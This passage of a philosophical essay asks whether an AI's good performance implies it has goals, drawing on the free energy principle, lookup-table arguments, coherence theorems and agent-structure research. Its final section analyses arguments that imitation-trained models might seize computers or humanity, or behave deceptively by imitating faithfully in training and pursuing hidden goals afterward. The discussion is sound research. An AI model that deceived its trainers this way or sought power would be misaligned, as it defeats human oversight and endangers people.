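If a system acts to fulfil an expectation, that expectation looks much like a goal. Some supporters of the free energy principle apply this reasoning far beyond animals. In a 2018 paper quoted by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Kirchhoff and others suggest thinking of any system with a Markov blanket as "some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) ‘agent’" that optimises the evidence for its own existence.

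The weak step is treating probable states as preferred ones. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week nearly always loses, so losing is their characteristic result and has a surprisal close to zero, but nobody would infer that they play in order to lose. Bruineberg's version avoids this problem by considering the states an animal must be in to stay alive. But which states those are depends on the animal's biology and cannot be determined from how often each state occurs. Trained networks have no obvious equivalent of these survival needs, since a network that controls a server room's cooling does not die if the room overheats.

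### A particle in a bowl of fluid

Molecules constantly jostle a microscopic particle that has sunk to the bottom of a bowl of fluid. If x is the particle's horizontal distance from the centre in standard deviations, then in the steady state its surprisal is x²/2 plus a constant, and its drift is proportional to minus the slope of that surprisal. If someone drags the particle from the centre to x = 3, its surprisal rises by 4.5 nats, and it then drifts back. Because it resists disturbance and keeps returning to its characteristic states, the argument above implies that it acts as if it preferred the bottom.

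In this system, surprisal is the particle's potential energy divided by a measure of the fluid's temperature, plus a constant. Saying that the particle descends its surprisal is therefore another way of saying that it sinks. An observer can change the supposed preference without touching the particle. Tilting the bowl moves the preferred place, and heating the fluid weakens the preference, because stronger collisions keep the particle further from the bottom. The particle stores no goal, because none of its internal states represents the bottom or could be altered to send it elsewhere. If a ridge separates it from the lowest point, it stays behind the ridge until chance collisions carry it over, even if there is an easy way round.

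Supporters can reply that they only meant such descriptions as "as if" claims. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston points out that the founding papers on the principle are full of such phrases. That reading makes the description of the particle harmless, but it also applies to a brain or a trained network if the principle is the only evidence offered.

### The Watt governor

The Watt governor regulates the speed of a steam engine. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, which closes a valve and reduces the steam. Philosophers often use the governor as an example of control without internal representation. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) showed in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* that it can nevertheless be described as minimising free energy.

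They write down a model of the engine "from the perspective of a governor". Let θ be the angle of the arms and θ₀ the angle at which they settle. The model treats θ as a noisy reading of a hidden variable x, which returns towards θ₀ at a rate α:

θ = x + noise,
x′ = −α(x − θ₀) + noise.

Let μ be the governor's supposed estimate of x. If both noise terms have a variance of 1 and the estimate is steady, the free energy is

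F = ½(θ − μ)² + ½α²(μ − θ₀)²,

plus a constant. The first term penalises an estimate that disagrees with the reading, and the second penalises one that disagrees with the expected angle. The supposed action is proportional to the remaining error, θ − μ.

Suppose the arms should settle at 60° but are at 70°. With α = 0.1, the estimate that minimises F is 69.9°. This differs from the reading by only 0.1°, so the valve barely moves. With α = 10, the estimate is 60.1°, and the difference of 9.9° drives the valve. So α determines whether the system adjusts its estimate to fit the reading or moves the valve to change the reading. With a very large α and suitable values for the other constants, Baltieri and colleagues recover the standard equation for how the engine's speed responds to the arms near equilibrium.

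The modeller chose both α and θ₀. Baltieri and colleagues call it a "category mistake" to look for the model inside the governor, because α and the noise terms express an observer's assumptions. They add that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

The equations also show that the attributed goal can be a poor match for the machine's purpose. The cosine of the settling angle θ₀ is proportional to the load on the engine. If the load rises by 20%, the angle falls from 60° to 53°, and the engine settles at a speed about 9% lower. A factory owner who wanted constant speed would call this an error. In the free energy description, 53° becomes the new expected angle, so the governor still counts as doing what it "prefers".

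*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model from having one. The governor is a model of its environment from an observer's point of view, but it does not have a model that it uses to make inferences. The paper suggests that we may say a system has a model when assuming it has one leads to new, testable predictions. The governor does not meet this criterion, since we can already predict what it does from ordinary mechanics.

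### The charge that the principle predicts nothing

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes argues that the principle is an unfalsifiable tautology. Anything that follows from it also follows from its premises, which he summarises as the system keeping itself intact and its internal conditions stable. So the principle cannot imply that an organism learns about its surroundings, because it would also apply to an organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment and might have no ability to learn. One commenter on the post argues that even rocks "learn" about their environment, because a rock's temperature is an inference about the temperature outside.

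Byrnes accepts the testable claim that the cortex predicts its sensory input, but objects that the free energy principle blurs this kind of prediction with a much weaker one. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather predicts in the stronger sense, because it produces a signal now that approximates a later one. A thermostat "predicts" a constant room temperature only in the sense that it turns on the heater when the room gets cold.

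Byrnes also doubts that the second sense is useful. He asks what happens if a thermostat's spring sticks, if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater starts, or if the heater can switch on only once an hour. These questions are easy for someone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback controller, but Byrnes bets that people who think of it as fulfilling predictions would find them very hard.

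Defenders of the free energy principle, including Friston and colleagues, usually argue that only the models built with it can be wrong. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Leventov compares the principle to Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from each symmetry in the laws of physics. In *The math is not the territory*, Andrews (2021) likewise uses the philosophy of scientific modelling to argue that both praise and criticism of the principle have largely been mistaken.

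This is a good answer to the charge of unfalsifiability, and Byrnes partly anticipates it. Noether's theorem is also a tautology in Byrnes's sense, but physicists who avoided it would end up proving it again in their ordinary work. By contrast, Byrnes has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to understand with the free energy principle than without it. Leventov replies that control theory suits systems that engineers design, but gives a very incomplete picture of brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. Leventov's main example is DishBrain, an experiment that connected cultured human and rodent neurons to a simulated game of Pong. The experimenters used ideas from active inference to design the feedback, and reported apparent learning within five minutes.

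DishBrain may well support a hypothesis about neurons, but it is not evidence that minimising free energy gives a system goals, because the free energy principle would have applied equally to cultures that learned nothing. Likewise, if the principle describes a trained network whether or not the network has stored goals, then the fact that it applies does not make stored goals any more likely.

Leventov concedes much of this. On Leventov's reading, the beliefs in the free energy principle are about what is happening outside the system over the same period, while goals are beliefs about the future. Leventov finds the usual step from the first kind of belief to the second unconvincing, and concludes that active inference is a theory of agency but the free energy principle is not.

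### Whose preferences?

A preference has to belong to something, and many accounts use the Markov blanket as the boundary between the agent and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this confuses two ideas. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a Markov blanket in the ordinary statistical sense. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, like a cell membrane. The mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist.

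Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. Spinal neurons make the leg kick in response to either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain. Suppose we take the brain's command as the internal variable. Its Markov blanket includes whatever directly affects it, whatever it directly affects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket therefore includes the spinal neurons and the hammer, although the hammer isn't part of the patient's surface. If we start from the spinal neurons instead, we get a different blanket, which includes another person's kick because that could also move the leg. The blanket depends on which variable we first called internal and on how finely we described the causes.

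Friston's simulation of a "primordial soup" involves similar choices. Particles move and affect one another until some of them appear to form a surface around the others. To find the blanket, the analysis takes the eight most densely connected particles as the inside. It counts only electrochemical influences, although the particles also push each other. Bruineberg and colleagues find no justification for this in the original paper.

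In the Chinese data centre, an analyst could draw the boundary around the neural network, around the network and its fans, or around the whole cooled room. The aisle's temperature is external in the first case and internal in the third, so "it keeps the aisle cool" could describe something the network does to its surroundings or something the room does to itself. The engineers had good practical reasons to treat the network as the controller, but a blanket calculation would need those reasons as an input.

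Critics describe the broader mistake as confusing the map with the territory. Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues for treating the models in this literature as tools that scientists use, not as models that organisms use. Friston and two co-authors answer such critics in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) replies that the charge is a general critique of scientific modelling. Physicists can reasonably describe planets with equations that no planet solves. But it would be a mistake to infer that planets solve those equations, and inferring a stored goal from a free energy model is the same kind of mistake.

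### The dark room

The best-known objection to the principle is that animals do not find a dark, quiet room and stay there. If organisms minimise surprise, they should do so, because nothing surprising ever happens in such a room.

The standard reply is that surprise depends on what an organism expects. An animal that expects light, food and company would find a dark room very surprising. If its prior gives darkness a probability of 1%, darkness has a surprisal of 4.6 nats and light only 0.01 nats, so the animal should leave.

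The reply works only if the animal keeps that prior. Suppose its expectations came from counting past hours, and it had spent 99 hours in the light and one in the dark. After 900 more hours in the dark, the count would be 901 dark hours out of 1,000. Darkness would then have a surprisal of 0.10 nats and light 2.3, so the animal would find light more surprising than darkness. To keep seeking the light, it needs an expectation that experience revises very slowly or not at all. The large α had this effect in the model of the governor.

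Bruineberg makes a similar point with the example of a hot shower. All the evidence supports the hypothesis "I am standing under a shower that is too hot", and a good scientist would accept it. A person instead has to treat being burned as extremely unlikely, and turn the tap until the evidence fits that expectation. Bruineberg concludes that if the brain is like a scientist, it must be a "crooked scientist", one committed in advance to the theory that it is alive. Such a brain needs an optimistic model of how the animal expects to flourish.

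An expectation that drives action and ignores contrary evidence is effectively a desire. Whether the reply simply assumes the goal depends on where the expectation comes from. If the expectation is just the distribution of states the animal actually visits, the reply explains nothing. Moles spend most of their lives in the dark, so darkness doesn't surprise them, and the principle fits an animal that stays in a dark room as well as one that leaves. If evolution has built the expectation into the nervous system, the animal has something like a stored goal. But then natural selection explains the goal, and biologists have to study the animal to find out what the goal is.

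In a computer simulation, the designer sets the agent's expectations, and *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026) treats such prior preferences as the counterpart of a goal function. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares agents with hard goals, which demand one exact outcome, and soft goals, which tolerate others. Some agents also had goal shaping, meaning intermediate goals on the way to the final one. In agents without goal shaping, some plans that failed at the task had a remarkably low expected free energy, so minimising it would not have made up for poorly specified preferences.

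### Grades of agency

Many supporters of the principle agree that a governor is not an agent in the way a person is, and have tried to distinguish the two within the theory. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) separate "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. The first covers swinging pendulums, which we can describe as inferring each other's states, and Watt governors, which we can describe as inferring the state of an engine. The second requires a system to select actions by the free energy it expects to follow from them. Their example is a simulated bacterium that learns to swim towards food. They say that systems of the first kind cannot actively change their relation to the environment. This fits a pendulum better than a governor, which acts on the engine by closing a valve.

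Another proposal is to measure the time depth of a system's generative model, which is how far the model extends into the past and future. A cup of tea cools towards room temperature at a rate that depends only on the present temperatures of the tea and the room. On this scale, the tea has a direction but no goals in the full sense, and the same is true of evolution, which adapts organisms without foresight. A person has goals because their model covers the results of actions they have not yet taken, as when someone adds cold milk because they predict how it will change the tea.

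This distinction is much closer to what people usually mean by a goal, but foresight alone is not enough, since a computer can forecast the weather ten days ahead without having any goal for the weather. The proposal therefore also requires the model to include the system's own actions and how bad each outcome is, and to be in the system itself. If an observer may supply the model, as with the governor, its depth shows how elaborate the observer's description is. For a trained network, one would first have to show that it predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions, which are steps 2 and 3 of the inference from performance to goals.

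A third scheme distinguishes reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour. A reactive system looks up its action in a table or gets it from a trained network, without considering the consequences. A "sentient" system, in the scheme's technical sense, compares the predicted consequences of different actions. An intentional system also has a definite end state, and works backwards from it to rule out actions that make no progress towards it. Thermostats are reactive, insects might be sentient, and mammals might be intentional. Simulations of cultured neurons playing Pong suggested that the cultures could be sentient but not intentional. The network that cooled the Chinese data centre would count as reactive unless it turned out to predict temperatures internally.

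The labels are contentious, but the scheme makes its extra assumptions clear. To work backwards from an end state, an agent needs a precise specification of that state and accurate knowledge of which states lead to which. In the simulations, the experimenters gave agents at the intentional level their end states.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all persist or return to a stable state, but for different reasons. A thermostat's standard of success comes from its user, whereas a cell's comes from its own organisation, because the cell continually rebuilds the parts that keep it going. They reserve "agency" for systems that also adjust how they interact with their environment in light of possible futures. Kiverstein and colleagues similarly want artificial agents to be the source of their own values, through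 self-sustaining patterns of behaviour.

The requirement that a system rebuild itself may be right as an account of life, but it is too strict as a test for stored goals. A guided missile does not rebuild itself, but it still steers towards a target that its operators can change.

### Cheese, shocks and a measure of agency

Friston, Constant and others have proposed a minimal definition of agency for AI. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require that an agent act on its own beliefs and desires, that its actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and that an observer can explain its actions by those internal states. They argue that active inference agents meet all three conditions, with the probabilities they assign to hidden states as beliefs and their prior preferences as desires.

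To measure degrees of agency, they use empowerment, the largest number of bits of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. They test it in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, assigned at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. It can't leave an arm once it has entered, so it makes the same observation from then on. The table shows how empowerment changes.

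| Situation | What the agent expects from its actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Left or right: cheese or shock, equally likely. Cue: one of two signals | 1 bit |
| After visiting the cue | Three different, known results | 1.585 bits |
| In either arm | The same observation whatever it does | 0 bits |

At the start, left and right have the same expected results, so the agent effectively has two options, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The cue raises the number of options to three, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues call the first level intermediate agency, the second high agency, and an empowerment of zero bits zero agency. They suggest that agents with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints, while highly empowered ones have to be governed through their preferences.

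Empowerment measures control, but it is a poor guide to goals. The same agent passes through all three levels in two moves, and its score drops to zero when it gets the cheese. An agent with the same beliefs that chose its actions at random would have the same empowerment in each place. Wilson and colleagues discuss a version that accounts for preferences, but it always gives an agent that loves cheese a score of zero, because that agent always makes the same choice. The scores also depend on how the designer divides up the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, which has 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start.

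The preferences have more influence on what the agent does. In the simulation, the researchers fixed the agent's beliefs by hand to match the true maze, and gave it a liking for cheese and an aversion to shocks. Suppose a designer gives cheese a preferred probability of 0.70, a shock 0.02 and each of the cue's signals 0.14. The expected free energy of an action is the average of minus the logarithm of these probabilities over its possible results, less the information the agent expects to gain. Entering an arm scores ½(0.36 + 3.91) = 2.13 nats. Visiting the cue scores 1.97 − 0.69 = 1.27, which is lower, so the agent visits the cue first. If the designer changes the shock to 0.10 and each signal to 0.10, an arm scores 1.33 and the cue 1.61. With the same maze, beliefs and rule of minimising expected free energy, the agent, which plans one step ahead, now enters an arm without visiting the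 cue.

So an active inference agent of this type does have a stored goal. Its preferences are a list of numbers in its memory, and editing the list changes what it pursues. Someone typed those numbers in, which is why an observer can read them so easily. Wilson and colleagues hope to apply their method to other kinds of AI systems, but an ordinary trained network contains no list labelled as preferences. An analyst would have to infer one from behaviour, which brings back the problem that many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same actions.

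## From a world model to goals: the missing premises

The proof in Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* assumes expected utility maximisation and derives only the model. It therefore doesn't support the commenter who took it to show that, at least under plausible conditions, trained networks will use internal models for something like expected utility maximisation. Even if a trained system contains a complete world model, it might not use the model to choose its actions (step 3 of the inference). If it does, it might still have no goals of its own (step 4).

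### Why a system with a model might plan

The best argument for step 3 is that planning saves space. Suppose a server room has 1,000 possible states and its controller has five actions, each with a fixed result in each state. Listing the result of every action in every state takes 5,000 entries, and a short program that searches this list can find a route from any state to any other. Storing the first action to take for each pair of start and target states would instead take 999,000 entries. If a target can be any set of states, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible targets, and no table could hold an answer for each. A network with a limited number of weights and a wide range of tasks may therefore do best by learning the list and searching it.

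*Convergence Towards World-Models* adds a reason based on how systems develop. A system starts without information about which features of its surroundings affect its score, so it benefits from picking up every regularity it can until it has a complete model that it can search.

Both arguments depend on a wide range of tasks. If the room's controller only ever has one target, a table needs just one action per state, or 1,000 entries. That is a fifth as long as the list of results, so saving space now favours the table. The network that cooled the Chinese data centre was in roughly this position, with one fixed task.

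### A planner's table and a forecaster

Suppose a planner decides each morning whether to run an extra cooling unit, at a cost of 1. Without the unit, the servers have a 40% chance of overheating, which costs 5. Leaving the unit off therefore costs 2 on average, so the planner runs it. An engineer has the planner work out its decision for every possible set of morning readings, stores the decisions in a table, and removes the planner.

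The table and the planner behave identically until something changes. If cheaper servers reduce the cost of overheating to 2, leaving the unit off costs only 0.8 on average. A planner given the new figure would leave it off, but the table still switches it on. The table's entries came from comparing outcomes, but using the table involves no comparison. Training could likewise do all the optimisation beforehand, leaving a network that only produces the answers.

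A forecaster has the opposite combination: it has a full model but takes no actions. Suppose a program can accurately predict the room's temperatures from its starting state and any schedule for the fans. The program has a world model in the sense that step 2 requires, but it doesn't choose a schedule. An engineer could connect it to a second program that selects the schedule with the coolest forecast, or to one that selects the hottest, without changing the forecaster.

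Training on varied control tasks is unlikely to produce either example, but both show that a system can contain a model, or information from which someone could extract one, without planning. Inferring planning from good performance therefore requires a further premise that rules out systems like the table.

### The agent-like structure problem

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, have tried to find that premise. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, considers a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. He asks whether the probability that such a system contains a world model and a search process must approach 1 as the system gets larger or undergoes more optimisation.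 Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof.

Wentworth uses "search" to mean any part of a system that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan that achieves it. It need not try every possible action. It must be mostly isolated from the rest of the system, so that the two interact only through the goal it receives and the plan it returns. The world model should also be a separate part, which takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Wentworth gives "zero credit" to solutions based on the good regulator theorem or standard coherence theorems, because those theorems show only that a system behaves like one with a certain structure.

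The distinction matters for predicting what a system will do in new conditions. *Behavior versus structure* argues that agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure produces such behaviour generally. For example, the planner and its table agreed until the cost of overheating changed.

People have proposed several counterexamples to the conjecture. A virus released into a large population makes people everywhere cough, but it has no model and does no planning. A computer set to exploit a security flaw after 24 hours may take over machines around the world. An animal species may spread across a continent and change every environment it enters.

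The usual reply is that most of these systems are not robust. The computer's attack works only until someone patches the flaw, while an agent that could plan would look for another flaw. A virus that doesn't evolve will eventually meet immunity or a vaccine. The spreading species is harder to dismiss, because natural selection keeps adapting it. One can say that natural selection has a model of the world, stored in DNA, and a very short-sighted kind of planning, but this uses "model" and "planning" very loosely.

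Alex Flint's counterexample is more relevant to neural networks. Flint describes an algorithm that plans well without storing an overall model of the world. It repeatedly samples a possible model, checks how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly to work better under that model, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence better.

Suppose the plan is a single fan speed. One model implies an ideal speed of 40%, another implies 80%, and the first fits the evidence three times as well. The adjustments balance at 50%, where three times the first model's smaller adjustment equals the second's. If the penalty for error rises with the square of the distance from the ideal speed, someone with 75% confidence in the first model should also choose 50%. The algorithm reaches that speed without ever storing the 75% belief in its memory.

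The algorithm still predicts how the plan would work out under each model, so it satisfies step 3, but it lacks Wentworth's separation into parts. A trained network might likewise plan in a way that nobody could divide into a model and a planner. Flint notes that a version without this separation generally takes more computation, and suggests that the interesting result would be a proof that the most efficient version must be separated.

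Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposes a more mathematical form. Agent structure here consists of a world model, a planner and a representation of values. The hoped-for theorem would give the least amount of agent structure a system could have, based on the length of its description, how long it ran and how well it performed. The environments must be diverse, because otherwise a trivial rule may succeed, as keeping to the left-hand wall does in any maze without loops. Altair did not yet call this even a conjecture, since most of its terms, including "amount of agent structure", had no definition.

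### Limits on size and data

The obvious way to exclude a lookup table is to limit the system's size. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) calculates how large a table must be. A table of n different questions and n different answers has 2n entries, and telling them apart takes at least log₂(2n) bits per entry on average, so the table needs at least 2n log₂(2n) bits. A one-megabyte program (8 million bits) could therefore hold at most about 214,000 question-answer pairs. If it answers more questions than that correctly, it must be doing something other than looking up stored pairs.

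The bound assumes that the table stores the questions as well as the answers. For 48,000 yes-or-no questions, half with each answer, the bound gives a minimum of about 110 kilobytes. But the table described earlier stored the right answers to all 48,000 questions in the recovery procedure in only 6 kilobytes, because each question's number shows where its answer is. One commenter on the post suggests counting the distinct answers instead. That would be safer, but it would give almost no minimum for a controller with only a few possible actions.

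A limit on training data has a similar effect. A network that saw 10,000 situations in training and succeeds in a million new ones cannot simply be repeating stored answers. It may still be adapting the answer from the most similar situation it has seen, which works well wherever similar situations call for similar actions.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* uses a growing environment instead of a fixed limit on size. It treats policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their input one symbol at a time. As the environment grows, any finite lookup table runs out of entries and falls back on a default action. So a policy cannot be a lookup table if its total success grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action.

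The proof then shows that such a policy must take at least two different actions, each in response to infinitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many states can do this only by returning to earlier states, so it must contain at least two distinct loops. The proof does infer structure from behaviour, but the structure is very simple. A device that runs the fans if the latest reading is high and stops them if it is low has two such loops. The post describes the feature as "a long way" from what an agent would need.

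Excluding tables also leaves many systems that are not planners. For example, a program could square the last digit of a number by calculating the digit and then looking up its square in a list of ten. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) suggests that language models work in a broadly similar way, by combining many short computations. Its commenters disagree about whether models that work this way can perform general search. A sceptic argues that each token, the unit of text a model writes, carries only about ten bits to the next stage of reasoning. Others reply that later stages can also read the network's earlier internal states, and that short computations can be combined into any program, as simple logic gates can.

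*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a more testable claim, that a model can do only tasks that closely resemble ones it was trained on. If so, the rarity of a task should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. One test is to compare a model's performance at chess and at "chmess", a version of chess with slightly altered rules. But the measure of similarity has to be chosen in advance, because otherwise one could explain any success by calling the task similar to something in the training data.

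### Consistent choices and utility functions

A well-known argument for step 4 starts from consistency. Suppose an agent will pay £1 to swap tea for coffee, £1 to swap coffee for juice, and £1 to swap juice for tea. If it starts with tea, a trader can sell it all three swaps in turn, leaving it with tea and £3 less. The agent's strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy (here, refusing to trade) would have been better for it whatever happened.

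Coherence arguments generalise from such cases to the claim that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A very capable agent would avoid such strategies, so it could be represented this way. Many writers have concluded from this that it would pursue goals, and would probably seek power and resources as means to them.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the representation is too easy to provide. A device that tosses a coin each minute to decide whether its fans run fast or slow can produce 1,024 different records in ten minutes. If an observer assigns a utility of 1 to the record that occurred and 0 to all the others, the device has achieved the best possible result. The observer can also assign every record the same utility, which makes tossing a coin an optimal policy even before the outcome is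 known. Shah's own example was a robot that only twitches. Nobody can exploit the robot through a series of bad trades, because it doesn't trade, but few people would say that it has a goal.

The observer's first utility function takes ten bits to specify, as many as the record, and predicts nothing about the eleventh minute. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object perfectly maximises some utility function of this kind, but argues that what matters is whether modelling the object as a maximiser is a good idea. If it is, the object's behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. This is a sensible repair, but the conclusion is now only that the object can be treated as if it had goals, and the evidence for that comes from prediction, not from a coherence theorem.

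AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* offers another reply to Shah. An agent that cares about several things does best, by its own standards, if it gives them consistent values and maximises the expected total. So if a system already has somewhat goal-like preferences, it has a reason to make them more consistent. That could explain how vague goals become definite, but not how a system without preferences would get them. Even an inconsistent agent may see no reason to change, since the drinker who lost £3, for example, got a preferred drink with each payment.

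Defenders can also argue that the pressure comes from training. If training scores a system by what eventually happens, strategies that keep returning to where they started will score badly, and training will tend to remove them. This is probably the best version of the argument, and many developers do train AI systems on the results of long tasks. But it adds a premise about how a system was trained, and defenders still have to show that training produces a goal rather than a set of habits that score equally well.

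Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step in the argument, claiming that no theorem connects dominated strategies to expected utility as the argument requires. The best-known candidate is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which shows that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. As Thornley points out, one of these is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one or regards them as equally good. The theorem assumes completeness rather than deriving it from the avoidance of dominated strategies.

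Suppose an agent choosing a server prefers a fast model at £90 to the same model at £100, but cannot rank either offer against a quieter model. No single utility function represents these preferences, because if the quiet model were exactly as good as the fast one at £90, it would have to be better than the fast one at £100. The agent might end up worse off by swapping the £90 offer for the quiet model and then swapping that for the £100 offer. It can avoid this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up.

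One critic replied that by this standard there are no voting impossibility theorems either, since nobody has shown that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem always hold. Arrow's theorem states that no method of combining ranked votes can meet a certain short list of conditions. Thornley answered that earlier authors had defined "coherence theorem", and that nothing meets their definition. Another post, *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, states the underlying claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

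The critic is right that a theorem with assumptions is still a theorem. But anyone who applies it to a trained system has to show that the system meets those assumptions, and completeness is a substantial one. Even with completeness, it would only follow that one can represent the system as a maximiser, which Shah showed to be a very weak claim.

### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares argued in 2023 that the ability to solve long tasks correlates with wanting things in a behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition does not depend on the system's feelings or internal parts.

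If a task has 100 steps, each with a 95% chance of going right, a system that only follows a fixed list of steps will complete it 0.6% of the time. If the system notices each failure and can retry that step once with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 78%. In real projects, a retry is often not enough. A supplier may go bankrupt or a city may refuse a permit, and nobody can plan the right response to every such event in advance. A system that regularly finishes such projects must keep finding new ways to reach the same result.

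This is a much better argument for step 4 than the argument from coherence, because it connects a measurable ability to persistent pursuit of an outcome. But it is partly true by definition, because "wanting" here means reaching a result despite obstacles, which is also what the tasks require. In this sense, a program "wants" to place an order if it resends the failed order until the supplier accepts it.

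The argument also leaves open where the target comes from and how long it lasts. A system may pursue a result for two years because a user's instruction stays in its memory, and drop it when the user deletes the instruction. The steering may be spread across several systems. A company can complete a long project by dividing it into short jobs and having managers check each result, even if some workers don't know or care what the project is for. A group of AI systems with a checking program could do the same.

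### Competence without a fixed goal

Goal-conditioned systems show most directly that a system can be skilled at achieving a goal without preferring it. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem take each goal as an input, so they can use the same knowledge of fans and valves to cool an aisle or to warm it, and their competence is no evidence that they favour either.

Wentworth's search process has the same form, since it takes a goal and returns a plan. So even a complete solution to Wentworth's version of the agent-like structure problem would show only that a system can pursue goals, not which goal it supplies to its search or whether that goal comes from training or from a user. Altair's version includes a representation of values, so solving it would come closer to step 4.

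In practice, skill and goals may be harder to separate. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* notes that some kinds of situational awareness suit certain goals better than others, and that planning to learn more ties knowledge closely to goals. It therefore predicts that parts that developed together will work better than parts mixed freely. If so, training on a narrow set of goals could produce a system that pursues those goals well and others badly. This bias in its abilities would not yet amount to a preference.

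A system that follows instructions could also be described as having a fixed goal, namely to do whatever the instruction requires. This description may fit all of its behaviour so far, but it is informative only if it predicts something that mere responsiveness to an input would not. For example, a system with a standing goal of fulfilling its present instruction might try to stop a user from changing that instruction, whereas a system that merely responds to its input, such as a thermostat, would not.

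### Imitators

Language models are first trained to predict text that people have written, so they are more like the forecaster than a controller. But several writers have argued that a sufficiently good predictor would develop goals, or contain something that has them. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people would take control of humanity and cause its extinction.

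They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of any person, so training that improves the imitation works against this outcome.

Four of the arguments they reject bear directly on goals. Two come from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The first, from 2008, is that good prediction requires deciding what to think about, so a predictor will contain a part that makes those decisions in pursuit of accuracy. That part might then try to seize more computers to make its predictions more accurate.

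Cohen and Hutter assume for the sake of argument that such a part exists, but doubt that it would form this plan. Its past choices have affected only the computation in which it runs, so the simplest account of what its choices do is confined to that computation. A predictor of human behaviour may contain a lot of information about the Earth, but an account in which the part's choices change the Earth needs an extra connection, for which the part has no evidence.

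Yudkowsky's second argument, from 2023, is that anything that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself contain that kind of reasoning. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning subroutine takes a goal, a set of actions and an account of their effects as inputs, and outputs only a plan. If it works out which emails to send to get computers manufactured, the result is a set of values in memory, and no computers get made unless something sends the emails. The system is like the forecaster, except that it contains a planner as well as a model. Step 3 could hold for the subroutine even if the whole system has no goal of its own.

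David Krueger makes a third argument, that "achieve X in the best way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so a network trained on human examples might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter answer that the training data rules this out, because people's best efforts, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, look nothing like taking over the world to make sure the paper succeeds.

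The fourth argument adapts Hubinger and colleagues' idea of deceptive alignment to imitators. A part of the network with its own goal might imitate people faithfully during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue the goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would contribute nothing except approval of what the imitating part produces, so training would tend to reuse its weights for something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, and that it becomes more complicated in networks that use the same weights for several purposes.

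These replies are convincing against the claim that imitation must lead to a bid for power, but less decisive about goals in general. People pursue goals, so a good imitator will often behave as if it had goals. The human record also doesn't show what people would do with abilities that nobody has ever had.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) gives an earlier, more exact guarantee for an imitator that can ask the person it is imitating to act in its place. If an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, the theorem limits how likely it can be with the imitator. The requests for help also quickly become rarer. The theorem therefore limits the danger from such an imitator, but it doesn't show whether the imitator has goals.

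Developers also use more than imitation to make current language models. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading models as reinforcement learning agents kept close to a purely predictive model by a penalty, and argue that this restraint can fail. Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement learning agents and long-term planners from their reassurance because these systems are trained to be competent, not to resemble people.

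### Premises that would complete the inference

The following five premises would let us validly infer from a trained system's good performance that it has goals of its own. The first is about every system of a given size, so one counterexample would refute it, but no number of tests could prove it. The other four are about only the system in question.

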